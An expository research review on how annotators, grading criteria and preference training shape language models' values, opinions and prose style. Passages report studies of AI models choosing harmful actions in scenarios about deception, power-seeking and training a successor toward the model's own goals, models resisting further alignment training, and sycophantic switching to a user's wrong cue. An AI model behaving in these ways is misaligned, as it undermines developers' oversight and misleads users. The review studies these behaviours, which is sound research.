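Written grading criteria extend an expert's influence well beyond the answers that person has read. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), researchers reused HealthBench criteria to assess 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. GPT-4.1 made 41,180 checks, and 6,152 of them used the 34 criteria that HealthBench shares across conversations. Each of those 34 was therefore used about 180 times on average.

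Criteria also depend on assumptions about a country's health system. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations for Japan, changing details such as emergency numbers, blood-pressure guidelines and available drugs. In one case, replacing only the name of a cough syrup would have penalised a true statement about the Japanese product's ingredients. When they graded answers from 18 models using both the adapted criteria and a plain translation, the verdict changed for 17.7% of the modified criteria, compared with 7.3% when they merely repeated the grading.

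The ranking of the models stayed broadly the same, so a translated test might be good enough for choosing between them. Scoring errors matter more in training, which uses the score of each answer. A model trained on the translated criteria would learn to avoid some advice that is correct in Japan.

The weights attached to criteria are another expert judgement, or sometimes a guess. *MedUPS* (2026) describes training a medical model with a reward based on four criteria, each scored from 0 to 2 by another model:

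reward = (3 × correct + specific + 2 × grounded + complete) / 14

A wrong and incomplete diagnosis scores 6 out of 14 if it has the right level of detail and fits the patient's notes. A correct diagnosis that fails all the other criteria also scores 6. With equal weights, the wrong diagnosis would score twice as much as the correct one. The researchers chose the weights in advance and did not test how much they affected the trained model.

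### Easier checks, more judges and assistance

The most direct remedy is to reward correctness where an automatic check exists. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness instead of an imitation of human judgement, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This works for programs with thorough tests and questions with known answers, but not for bedside manner or the readability of code.

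Having several experts label each item can correct individual mistakes. If each has a 75% chance of choosing the right answer, a majority of three will choose it 84% of the time. But if an error is so subtle that each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right 35% of the time. Extra experts help most when they have different training and check different things. A developer that records their disagreements can see where a single label would be misleading.

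Clearer instructions and questions also help annotators agree. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) reports that better instructions raised the share of cases in which all three annotators agreed about correctness from 61% to 75%. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Adding a patient's age or medication to the prompt may therefore reduce disagreement more than hiring another doctor would, although missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation.

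Models can also do part of the work. In the Japanese project, GPT-5.5 searched for local guidance and drafted changes, a specialist accepted or revised them, and two other physicians reviewed the result without knowing who had written each criterion. Both approved 94% of the criteria. They flagged problems in 5% of the model's drafts that specialists had adopted, compared with 14% of the plain translations that specialists had kept. But approving criteria is easier than writing them, and reviewers may overlook something missing from the draft.

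A model could help annotators choose the preferred answer by writing tests for a program, breaking a long answer into claims or arguing against it. Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of such help have not tested it on subtle, misleading errors, which unaided annotators are most likely to miss.

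## Training experiments: do annotators' traits enter a model, and do they survive further training?

Differences between annotators matter to a chatbot's users only if training passes them on to the model. Researchers can test this by training copies of one model on different people's labels and comparing the results. To test whether a difference lasts, they would then train the copies further on other people's labels and measure how much of the difference remains. Several groups have run the first test on a small scale. Evidence on lasting effects comes mostly from experiments that varied the training text and involved no annotators.

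### Models trained on one group's labels

In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) showed 1,000 people on MTurk and Prolific pairs of similar, often toxic comments that mentioned different groups, and asked whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one and keep the other. Participants also guessed what the average American would say. Answers varied with age, politics and education. The odds of accepting unequal treatment were 21% lower for people whose education ended with high school than for graduates.

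The researchers then trained small language models to predict the labels, one for each group of annotators. Most of these labels were guesses about the average American, so the models learned those guesses rather than the annotators' own opinions. If a group's outlook had entered its model, that model should have predicted the group's labels best, but usually it did not. The model trained on non-White annotators' labels predicted those annotators' other labels with 55.6% accuracy, on a measure where guessing scores 50%, while the model trained on White annotators' labels scored 58.4% on the same test. The model trained on younger annotators' labels also predicted older annotators' labels better than the model trained on older annotators' labels did.

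Some groups' labels were easier to predict, whichever model predicted them. Lerner and colleagues suggest this may be because the groups differed in how many labels they supplied and how much their members agreed. The models' accuracy on a common test set also differed significantly by the gender, race and age of the annotators whose labels they were trained on. The choice of group therefore affected the models, but in no clear direction.

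The test could not detect whether a model had learned one group's tendency to say "unfair" more often than another group. Before scoring a model on a group's labels, the researchers reset its cut-off between "unfair" and "not unfair" to suit that group, which would have cancelled out any such tendency. The result is therefore evidence against groups having distinct views about particular pairs, but we can learn little from it about whether a general leaning enters a model.

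*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that more closely resembled chatbot training. The researchers had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers on a five-point scale for five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The researchers then used DPO to train separate copies of seven open models (1 to 14 billion parameters) on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the new models' answers.

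| Groups compared | Quality scored | Difference between their models (first minus second) |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal and conservative | Emotional awareness (0 or 1) | +0.049 |
| White and Black | Emotional awareness (0 or 1) | +0.046 |
| Female and male | Toxicity (0 to 1) | −0.035 |

In the first row, about five more answers in every hundred counted as emotionally aware when the model was trained on liberals' ratings. All three differences were statistically significant, and each appeared only in the quality the annotators had rated. For example, models trained on women's toxicity ratings were no more emotionally aware than those trained on men's.

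Using seven models makes the result look more reliable than it is. In each comparison, all seven learned from the same two sets of ratings, so any quirk of the people who took part could appear in every model. Only 138 participants were Black, and they gave 690 ratings of emotional awareness. The significance tests account for differences between models, but not for the chance that a different 138 Black participants would have given different ratings. Training models on two random halves of the same group would show how large a gap arises by chance.

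It is also unclear what the models learned. Conservative and Black participants tended to rate more answers as emotionally aware than liberal and White participants did. DPO needs pairs in which one answer was rated higher than the other, and raters who give most answers high marks may supply fewer clear contrasts. Models trained on their ratings may have learned less about emotional awareness, rather than a different idea of it. The effect sizes fit this explanation, because training on everybody's ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.083 compared with no training, so a gap of 0.049 could mean that one group's ratings had much less effect than the other's.

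Training on all the ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the gap between the models trained on men's and women's ratings. When the researchers kept only the majority's rating of each answer, toxicity fell by 0.158. That is 0.084 less, a difference more than twice the gap between the men's and women's models. Having fewer labels does not fully explain this difference, because averaging also leaves one rating per answer, and it reduced toxicity by 0.229. At least on this task, a developer's rule for settling disagreements can therefore change a model more than the choice between male and female annotators.

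### Different labels, similar behaviour

Two sets of labels can disagree and still train similar models. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, taught a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run. Crowds of 50 people chose the better of two clips, while a program labelled clips by the task's official score. The human and synthetic labels mostly matched, but less closely for some tasks and rounds of feedback. The figures trained on each set of labels performed almost equally well until the last of ten rounds.

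After that round, the figures trained on human labels fell behind those trained on the program's labels. The gap was widest for standing, the task on which people and the program had agreed least. There, the figure trained on human labels earned 61% of the score of a figure trained directly on the official measure, while the figure trained on the program's labels earned 96%. Metcalf and colleagues think people found it harder to choose between clips as they came to look more like the goal. The difference would not have shown up in a comparison made earlier in training.

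Labels can also carry a bias unrelated to the quality of the answers. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) found that a biased model acting as judge could shift a small model's preferences through its labels alone. The shift was clear for two of the three targets they tried and weak for the third.

### How a model acquires a stance

The question of what lasts needs a study that follows models from one stage of training to the next. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, did this for opinions. They took 550 questions from PRISM, the collection of conversations with people from 75 countries, with 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. At regular points in training, a model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was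 neutral towards the topic, and the researchers averaged these probabilities:

value on a topic = (average probability of support, of neutrality, of opposition)

drift = value at the end of a training stage − value at the start

If the average probability of a neutral answer about immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.68, the drift towards neutrality is +0.38. The researchers also recorded how early in a training stage the probability neared its highest or lowest value. Two of them checked 100 classifications by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

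The researchers started with base models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families and gave each supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on either WildChat or Alpaca. WildChat contains real people's conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Alpaca contains instructions and answers that an earlier OpenAI model wrote, starting from 175 human examples. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, and neither is meant to teach political opinions.

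Training on WildChat and training on Alpaca both changed the models' opinions. On immigration, WildChat moved the 3-billion-parameter Llama model 0.38 towards neutrality, and the shift came close to its peak within the first tenth of training. Alpaca left the same model's neutrality almost unchanged but raised its support for immigration by 0.15. These shifts matched the stances in the training data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral, while 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

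WildChat's neutrality came mostly from GPT-3.5. In a sample of the dataset's neutral conversations, 62% were refusals and 38% gave a balanced discussion. The new models thus learned an older chatbot's tendency to refuse, which OpenAI's annotators and instructions may have helped produce.

If SFT generally sets a model's stance, the people who wrote example answers for early chatbots may have influenced those models' opinions more than the people who ranked answers. This distinction matters less for InstructGPT, because the same forty or so OpenAI contractors did both jobs. Annotators' direct influence on stance has probably shrunk, because models now write most SFT examples.

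### Why ordinary preference data changed little

Bhatia and colleagues next trained the models on two widely used preference datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. HH-RLHF holds the choices of Anthropic's early crowdworkers, while UltraFeedback's labels come from AI feedback. The researchers compared the algorithms PPO, DPO and SimPO. PPO is the usual reinforcement learning method in RLHF. SimPO is a relative of DPO that uses no reference model and largely stops adjusting the model once the chosen answer leads the rejected one by a set margin.

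The models mostly kept the stances that SFT had given them, and the researchers describe the drift as minimal to none. But some of their UltraFeedback results show larger shifts. SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27 and for immigration by 0.18, and PPO raised support for climate action by 0.20. These shifts are smaller than the 0.38 that WildChat produced, but a user might well notice a 27-point rise in support.

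The general stability likely arose because the chosen and rejected answers in each pair usually took the same position. The researchers found very little distance between the two answers' stances for most pairs in both datasets. The answers differed more in length, tone and writing style. An annotator choosing between two neutral answers about abortion can't express a view on abortion through that choice.

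The formula for the end point of training gives the same result. For two answers that differ only in one trait, it reduces to:

odds of the trait after training = odds in the reference model × exp(reward gap / β)

If the labels don't favour either side, the reward gap is zero, and because exp(0) is 1, the odds stay the same as in the reference model. A trait can therefore survive later training simply because the new data is unrelated to it.

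On this evidence, preference labels have probably had only a modest effect on chatbots' political opinions. But the answers did differ in tone and wording, where an annotator's taste would show most easily. Bhatia and colleagues measured only stance, so their experiment could have changed a model's prose style considerably without changing its opinions.

### When the two answers take opposite sides

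To test whether preference training can change a model's opinions at all, the researchers had a larger model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. One version of the dataset always labeled the supporting answer as the chosen one, and the other reversed the labels. The text was the same in both versions, as if two groups of annotators with opposite convictions had judged the same answers.

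The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT on WildChat. The first figure in each cell is the rise in support when the labels favoured support, and the second is the rise in opposition when the labels favoured opposition.

| Topic | DPO | PPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.84 / +0.90 | −0.01 / +0.01 | +0.43 / 0.00 |
| Climate action | +0.44 / +0.57 | +0.05 / +0.04 | +0.24 / +0.02 |
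| Immigration | +0.53 / +0.46 | 0.00 / +0.08 | +0.15 / +0.02 |
| Death penalty | +0.30 / +0.81 | 0.00 / +0.14 | −0.01 / −0.01 |

With DPO, reversing the labels was enough to produce models with opposing opinions. Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO strengthens stances the model already leans towards and only partly overcomes others, which may be true for immigration but doesn't fit abortion. The model's average probability of opposing abortion rose by 0.90, so it must have ended at 0.90 or higher, leaving little of the model's former neutrality.

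The differences between algorithms are harder to interpret. Some of DPO's greater effect may come from its learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Following published recommendations, the researchers set it twenty times higher for DPO than for PPO or SimPO. PPO also moved the model much further in some conditions, so it does not always preserve earlier values. When the researchers weakened the penalty for drifting from the reference model, the drift grew, as expected from the formula. When they started from the Llama model trained on Alpaca, PPO with opposing labels raised opposition to immigration by 0.37 and to progressive economic policy by 0.54.

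Fewer than 10,000 pairs could overturn the stance that training on about 256,000 WildChat conversations had produced. So an early trace may survive a very large amount of later training on other subjects but disappear after training on a small dataset that addresses it directly. We could not tell from the number of labels a developer has collected since 2022 whether its first annotators' tastes are still there.

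### Effects that survive identical post-training

A stricter test of persistence is to give models different early training and then the same later training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with text about AI. They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and behaved well (for one model) or badly (for the other).

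The models then chose between a safe and a harmful action in thousands of short scenarios, such as whether to train a successor to follow the developers' goals or the model's own. Before post-training, the ordinary model chose the harmful action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI.

All four models then went through the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations and the same DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model now chose the harmful action 34% of the time, and the other model still chose it 9% of the time.

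The safety examples in the later training covered toxic language and requests for dangerous help, while the scenarios tested such things as deception and the pursuit of power. As with political stances, an early tendency lasted through data that mostly did not address it. Tice and colleagues ran each version only once because of the cost, so they could not measure how much identical runs would differ.

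In one of the four models, extra documents about badly behaved AI had raised the rate of harmful choices to 51%, but after post-training that model unexpectedly did better than the ordinary model. The researchers suggest that post-training may target a bad behaviour more easily when the model has seen more of it. If so, early influences can alter what later training does, rather than simply fading at a steady rate. Someone who saw only the finished models would infer the wrong direction for the original influence.

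In another comparison, the researchers added the good examples only in the last 1% of base training, and used about a tenth as many. After post-training, that model made harmful choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on them throughout. Late data can evidently have a large effect for its size. This would help annotators' labels, which come later still, to have a lasting effect, but it would also give the last annotators more influence than the first.

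In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, cited by Tice and colleagues, Ji and others found evidence that models resist further training and tend to revert towards behaviour learned in pretraining. This effect, known as alignment elasticity, seems to grow with model size and the amount of pretraining data. An annotator's influence might then be among the first things to disappear, because preference labels make up a tiny part of the training data. If annotators favoured something the base model already tended to do, that tendency would last, but not because of their labels.

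### Annotators or pretraining?

Pretraining is therefore a serious rival explanation for any bias that persists across versions of a chatbot. It can influence even the reward model, which is supposed to represent annotators' preferences. A reward model usually starts as a language model, which developers adapt to produce a score instead of the next word. It keeps associations from its original training text, and those associations may decide the score on questions that the preference labels leave open. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), which includes controlled experiments in training reward models, argues that this happens with values. Two developers could thus buy labels from the same people and still end up with reward models that favour different things.

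Other biases seem to arise mainly in post-training. One is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to go along with the user. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to the base and tuned versions of five models. They asked each question with and without a misleading cue, such as a remark that the user believed the answer was C. They counted how often a model answered correctly without the cue but switched to the wrong answer the cue suggested.

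| Model | Switches, base version | Switches, tuned version (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | 3,680 |

These are counts, not rates, so they exaggerate the contrast if the base versions answered fewer questions correctly and therefore had fewer right answers to abandon. But the researchers also found that the pattern of internal activity that distinguished giving in from keeping the original answer was three to five times weaker in the four base models that rarely switched.

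Qwen is the exception. Alibaba used earlier post-trained Qwen models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it, which may explain the difference. Gupta and colleagues point out that their comparison can't test this explanation. If it is right, a habit that looks like a product of pretraining could have begun with the annotators of an earlier model.

Even if post-training causes a bias, annotators may not be the source, because the tuned models also learned from example answers and their developers told annotators what to reward. To separate the effect of annotators from that of pretraining, researchers would train at least two base models on labels from each of two annotator pools. If a trait appears in both base models with one pool's labels but not with the other's, it probably comes from the annotators. If it appears in only one base model, whichever pool did the labelling, it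 probably comes from pretraining. Ali and colleagues did something close to this, and the gaps between groups were consistent across their seven models. That is the best evidence here that annotators' traits can enter a model independently of its pretraining, though the differences were small and were measured immediately after training.

### The missing experiment: pool A, then pool B

None of these studies trained a model on labels from one pool of annotators and then on labels from another, as happens when a developer changes its workforce. To test this, researchers could have two pools, A and B, judge the same pairs of answers, so that any difference in the labels came from the annotators. They could then train a model on A's labels, retrain it with growing amounts of B's, and measure how much of A's influence remained.

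The result depends on how the developer uses B's labels. In the earlier example of cheerful openings, pool A prefers the cheerful answer 54% of the time, pool B is evenly divided, β is 0.1, and the original SFT model opens cheerfully half the time. The developer could train one reward model on both pools' labels, as Meta did with successive batches for Llama 3. The developer could also keep training the model that learned from A, using that model as the new reference, or go back to the SFT model and use B's labels alone. If training reaches the ideal end point, the shares of cheerful openings are as follows.

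| B's labels for each of A's | Labels combined | Training continues from A's model | Training restarts from the SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 83% | 50% |
| 3 | 60% | 83% | 50% |
| 9 | 54% | 83% | 50% |

Only the first method makes A's influence fade gradually as B's data grows. In the second, it never fades, because labels from an evenly divided pool don't shift the model in either direction. If B instead preferred the cheerful answer 46% of the time, continued training would bring the model back to 50%, and a restart would take it down to 17%. Real training will be less tidy, because learning about other things can disturb a trait by accident, and elasticity could pull the model back towards its pretraining whatever B prefers.

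The comparison also needs a model that learned from B in both stages. Otherwise the researchers could mistake the effects of longer training for the loss of A's influence. The share that remains would be:

share of A remaining = (trait after A then B − trait after B then B) / (trait after A alone − trait after B alone)

Suppose the model opens cheerfully 83% of the time after A alone and 50% after B alone, a gap of 33 points. If it does so 60% of the time after A then B, and 50% after B then B, the gap is now 10 points, so the remaining share is 10/33, or about 30%. A share of 100% would mean that B had changed nothing, and 0% would mean that no measurable trace of A was left.

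Some of B's pairs should differ in the trait and others should not, since Bhatia and colleagues' results suggest that whether the pairs differ matters more than the number of labels. The researchers should also repeat the experiment with fresh samples of annotators from each pool, which Ali and colleagues did not do. After training on the last of B's labels, they could train the models on unrelated text to see whether A's influence returns.

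Researchers would need only about 610 independent labels from each pool to have an 80% chance of telling a 54% preference from a 46% one at the usual 5% significance level, though they would need more if each annotator supplied several labels. For a first attempt, they could use existing data by dividing the paid annotators of the Community Alignment dataset into pools by age or country. A test of pay would need new labels from annotators randomly assigned to piece rates or hourly wages.

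## Released models: can annotators' English be found in chatbot prose?

Developers have changed their annotators many times, but not as an experiment. Outsiders can still compare models released before and after a change, or compare a base model with the chatbot built on it, and look for features that probably came from the annotators. Most have looked for traces of a particular country's English, and the best-known candidate for such a trace is the word "delve".

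### The "delve" conjecture

In April 2024 the journalist Alex Hern argued in *The Guardian* that ChatGPT overused "delve" because Africans had helped to train it. According to Hern, the word is much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English, and workers used it in the example questions and answers they wrote, so the system "writes slightly like an African". *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) quotes Hern and criticises his argument.

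The overuse itself is well documented. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) counted words in PubMed, a database of biomedical abstracts. "Delves" rose from 0.21 uses per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. In abstracts they generated with ChatGPT-3.5, it appeared 183 times per million. They found 21 words, including "intricate", "showcasing" and "underscores", that ChatGPT used more than human authors did and that had become more common without any scientific reason.

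There is less evidence that "delve" is especially Nigerian. Juzek and Ward checked the International Corpus of English, which has about a million words for most of the varieties it covers, and found no variety in which the 21 words were especially common. But "delve" appears only about once or twice per million words in ordinary news and Wikipedia text, so a country could use it twice as often without the difference showing up in samples this small. Ugwuanyi used a much larger collection of online news and found that "delve into" was most common in several Asian countries and territories, including Malaysia, Hong Kong and India. Nigeria and Ghana were not among the top users. However, Hern's claim was about business English rather than news. The news collection also runs from 2010 to the present, so some of its text may come from ChatGPT.

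It is also unclear how many Nigerians trained ChatGPT. None of the 18 InstructGPT contractors who gave a nationality was Nigerian. In an interview for Science Friday's *‘Delving’ Into The ‘Realm’ Of AI Word Choice* (2025), Ward said the people giving feedback were probably in poorer countries, but added that "we don't know for sure". Annotators may suppress their own English at work. Ugwuanyi cites interviews with annotators from six countries, including Nigeria and Kenya, who felt constrained by strict quality rules based on Western norms.

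A Nigerian origin would also have to account for words other than "delve". One ranking of ChatGPT's favourite words, based on 50,000 answers, put "delve" ninth, behind "explore", "captivate" and "tapestry". Ugwuanyi thinks critics singled out "delve" because of their attitudes to English from Africa and Asia. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports that models overuse words for similar ideas, such as emphasis and innovation, in many unrelated languages. An English dialect could not cause this directly, although the paper suggests that models may carry preferences learned in English over to words with similar meanings in other languages.

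The overused words have changed too. When Juzek and Ward repeated their test with OpenAI's later GPT-4o-mini, "delves" fell from 183 to 23 uses per million, while "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. They suggest that OpenAI may have intervened, or that annotators may have reacted against overused words, though the change could also be an artefact of their method. If annotators' home dialect explains the first model's vocabulary, something else probably explains the change.

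### Do people like those in the workforce prefer these words?

Hern's conjecture was about answers that workers wrote. Juzek and Ward instead tested whether annotators favor certain words when they choose between answers. For their first study, they recruited 201 people in India and showed them pairs of abstracts by ChatGPT-3.5, one with at least three of the 21 words and one with none. Participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference was not significant.

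When "delve" appeared in the first sentence of an abstract, about 58% of participants chose the other abstract. In the remaining pairs, about 52% chose the abstract with the favoured words, which could easily be chance. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already recognised "delve" as a sign of AI. If so, their dislike of it is weak evidence of what annotators preferred before the word became associated with ChatGPT. Juzek and Ward also had ChatGPT work the favoured words into the abstracts, which may have made the writing clumsy.

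Juzek and Ward changed their method in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025). They began with two versions of a small Meta model, Llama 3.2 Base and its assistant version, Llama 3.2 Instruct. They cut 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 in half and had both models continue each abstract from its first half. Each model produced more than two million words.

Instruct used the verb "underscore" 125 times per million words, compared with 4 for Base. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 per million in Base to 51 in Instruct, which the paper reports as an increase of more than 8,000%. The increase is clear, but the exact percentage means little because Base used the word only about once. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and it used 813 of them more often than the human authors had in the real second halves.

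These habits therefore arose mostly after the base model was trained. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible source because they know of no evidence that the other steps cause overuse. But Meta also trained its Llama 3 models on text written by its own models, and imitating that text could spread an overused word without any annotator choosing it.

To find out whether people prefer these words, Juzek and Ward had Instruct write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. They gave each version a score by adding up, for all its words:

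word score = percentage increase from Base to Instruct / 1,000

A word that Instruct used twice as often as Base, an increase of 100%, adds 0.1 to the score, and one that it used 21 times as often adds 2. The researchers removed every version that contained any of the 21 words from the earlier study, so no participant saw "delve". They then chose 30 pairs of abstracts that were similar in length and content but far apart in score. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7.

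The researchers recruited 400 people, 90% from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia, to resemble the workforce they believe developers use. After they excluded 46.8% of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, 4,039 ratings remained. Participants chose the high-scoring version 52.4% of the time.

The evidence for this preference is too weak to call it highly significant, as the paper does. The main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each remaining participant gave about 19 of them. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs, but they tested whether its average differed from zero rather than from 50%, which would be an even split. The model's figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split. Chance alone would produce a gap at least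 this large in about 13% of such experiments.

"Nuanced" had the steepest rise of any word, yet participants chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% when it did not. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out to people, as "delve" had, but they noticed the pattern only after collecting the data.

Even if the preference is real, its cause is unknown. Nobody from Britain or the United States judged the same pairs, so the experiment cannot show whether Africans like these words more than other people do. The participants were also young, averaging 30, and almost all of the overused words were becoming more common before ChatGPT, so young people anywhere might favour them. Juzek and Ward suggest a third explanation, that people who skim an unfamiliar text take certain words as a sign of quality. If so, the attention checks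 may have removed the people who would have shown the effect most strongly.

To separate these explanations, researchers could give the same pairs to younger and older people in both Nigeria and the United States, and set a time limit for half of each group. They would need about 6,800 independent ratings per group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 52.4% in one group from 50% in another.

### Llama before and after the Remotasks withdrawal

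Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, looked for Nigerian English in released models. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Remotasks withdrew from Nigeria between the two releases, in March 2024. If Nigerians had helped to train Llama 2 but not Llama 3.1, Llama 2's chat version might show more of their style. Chooi left out Llama 3 because it appeared only a month after the withdrawal.

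Chooi had the base and chat versions of both models answer prompts from two public tests, and counted every pair of neighbouring words in the output. The comparison texts were about 400,000 words of written Nigerian English and a much larger sample of written American English. To measure how far the model's word pairs were from those in each corpus, Chooi used the Jensen-Shannon distance:

distance(P, Q) = √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)), where M = (P + Q) / 2

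KL(P‖M) = sum over all word pairs of P × log₂(P / M)

P and Q are the shares of each word pair in the two texts, and M is the average of the two. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the texts have no word pairs in common. Suppose two texts contain only the pairs "it is" and "is not". The shares are 80% and 20% in one text, and 50% each in the other. The averages are 65% and 35%, and the distance is 0.27.

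| Model | Distance from Nigerian corpus | Distance from US corpus | US minus Nigerian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

A larger number in the last column means the model is closer to the Nigerian corpus relative to the American one. Post-training raised this number by 0.0033 in Llama 2 and lowered it by 0.0016 in Llama 3.1, a difference of 0.0049. Chooi describes this as Llama 2 moving towards Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 moving away.

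In absolute terms, both chat models moved away from both corpora. Llama 2's distance from the Nigerian corpus grew by 0.0033 and its distance from the American corpus by 0.0066, so it became relatively more Nigerian only because it moved further from the American corpus. Llama 3.1 moved much further from both, by 0.0176 from the Nigerian corpus and 0.0160 from the American.

Chooi gives no margin of error for the 0.0049, and small samples of text can differ a lot by chance. Even the two base models, which are almost the same distance from each corpus, are 0.6062 from each other. Repeating the calculation on random halves of the prompts would show how much the result varies.

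The corpora also differ in more than nationality. Both base models are closer to the Nigerian corpus, although Chooi describes their training text as predominantly American. A likely reason is a difference in genre, which Chooi acknowledges as a limitation. If the Nigerian corpus contains more formal or explanatory prose, any chatbot that becomes more textbook-like will also appear to become more Nigerian.

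Chooi's examples fit this explanation as well as they fit the Nigerian one. To find them, Chooi gave each word pair a score:

score = (Nigerian share − US share) × (rise in Llama 2 from post-training − rise in Llama 3.1)

The top pairs on the Nigerian side include "it is", "is not", "should be" and "such as". Those on the American side include "it's a", "do you", "i was" and "and then", which could come from fiction or conversation. Chooi points out that Nigerian writers tend to avoid contractions because formal English is a mark of education, although a survey at one Nigerian university found that 87% of students used contractions in writing. The examples cannot confirm the overall result, because the lists include only pairs that fit the pattern. Pairs that rose in Llama 2 but are more typical of American English get negative scores, so the lists leave them out.

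Chooi argues that post-training in general does not explain the missing contractions, because Llama 3.1 moved towards contractions. That follows, but the difference between the models could still reflect a change in what Meta wanted, since the company could have asked for a more relaxed tone in the later one.

By contrast, Chooi found more word pairs containing "delve" itself in Llama 3.1's chat output (12) than in Llama 2's (7), from outputs of similar size. Each use of the word normally falls into two pairs, so the number of uses may be about half as large. Chooi notes that post-training made "delve" eight times as common in Llama 2 and six times as common in Llama 3.1, but the base models' outputs had only one and two such pairs, respectively. The counts are too small to show that Llama 3.1 uses the word more, and Chooi draws no conclusion from them. They also give no sign that "delve"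 declined after Nigerians lost access to Remotasks.

There is also no direct evidence that Nigerians worked on Llama 2. Chooi infers it from Scale AI's wide use in the industry and from Meta's purchase of a stake in Scale in 2025, two years after Llama 2 came out. Even if they did, their influence may have continued after the closure, because Meta reused older preference labels in Llama 3's reward models.

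### Whose opinions tuned models reflect

Other researchers have looked for annotators' opinions instead of their English. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. They compared the probability that a model gave to each option with the answers of 60 groups of Americans:

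alignment = 1 − (distance between the two sets of answers / largest possible distance)

The distance depends on the order of the options. Suppose a question has four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and a model always picks the first while a group always picks the second. The distance is one step out of a possible three, so the alignment is 0.67.

| Model | Very conservative | Liberal | Income under $30,000 | Income $100,000 or more |
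|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21, base | 0.805 | 0.786 | 0.825 | 0.794 |
| AI21, tuned | 0.778 | 0.788 | 0.813 | 0.790 |
| OpenAI, base (davinci) | 0.772 | 0.774 | 0.801 | 0.777 |
| OpenAI, tuned (text-davinci-003) | 0.661 | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.708 |

OpenAI's base model was closer to poorer Americans than to richer ones, and about equally close to liberals and the very conservative. Its tuned model was closer to liberals than to the very conservative, and closer to the rich than to the poor. But the tuned model was further than the base model from all four groups, just as Llama 2's chat version was further from both corpora. It became more liberal only in the sense that it moved away from liberals less than from the very conservative. The tuned model from AI21, an Israeli company, stayed much nearer to its base model, so human feedback does not always produce a shift like OpenAI's.

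Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models resemble the InstructGPT contractors, who were mostly young and had degrees. They warn in a footnote that this does not recover the annotators' views from the model, because OpenAI has not published the data or the workforce behind its commercial models. The match is also loose, because few of the contractors are known to have been American, and a survey of Americans does not show how a Filipino or Bangladeshi graduate would answer. InstructGPT had almost no annotators over 65, and the tuned models represent that age group poorly, but so do the base models, which no annotator had influenced.

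One of the tuned models, text-davinci-003, also concentrated its answers far more than any group of people did. It typically gave more than 99% of the probability to a single option, and its answers corresponded to an approval rating of over 99% for Joe Biden. Preference training can turn a modest lean toward one answer into near-unanimity, so a model's answers can't be used to estimate how many annotators held a view.

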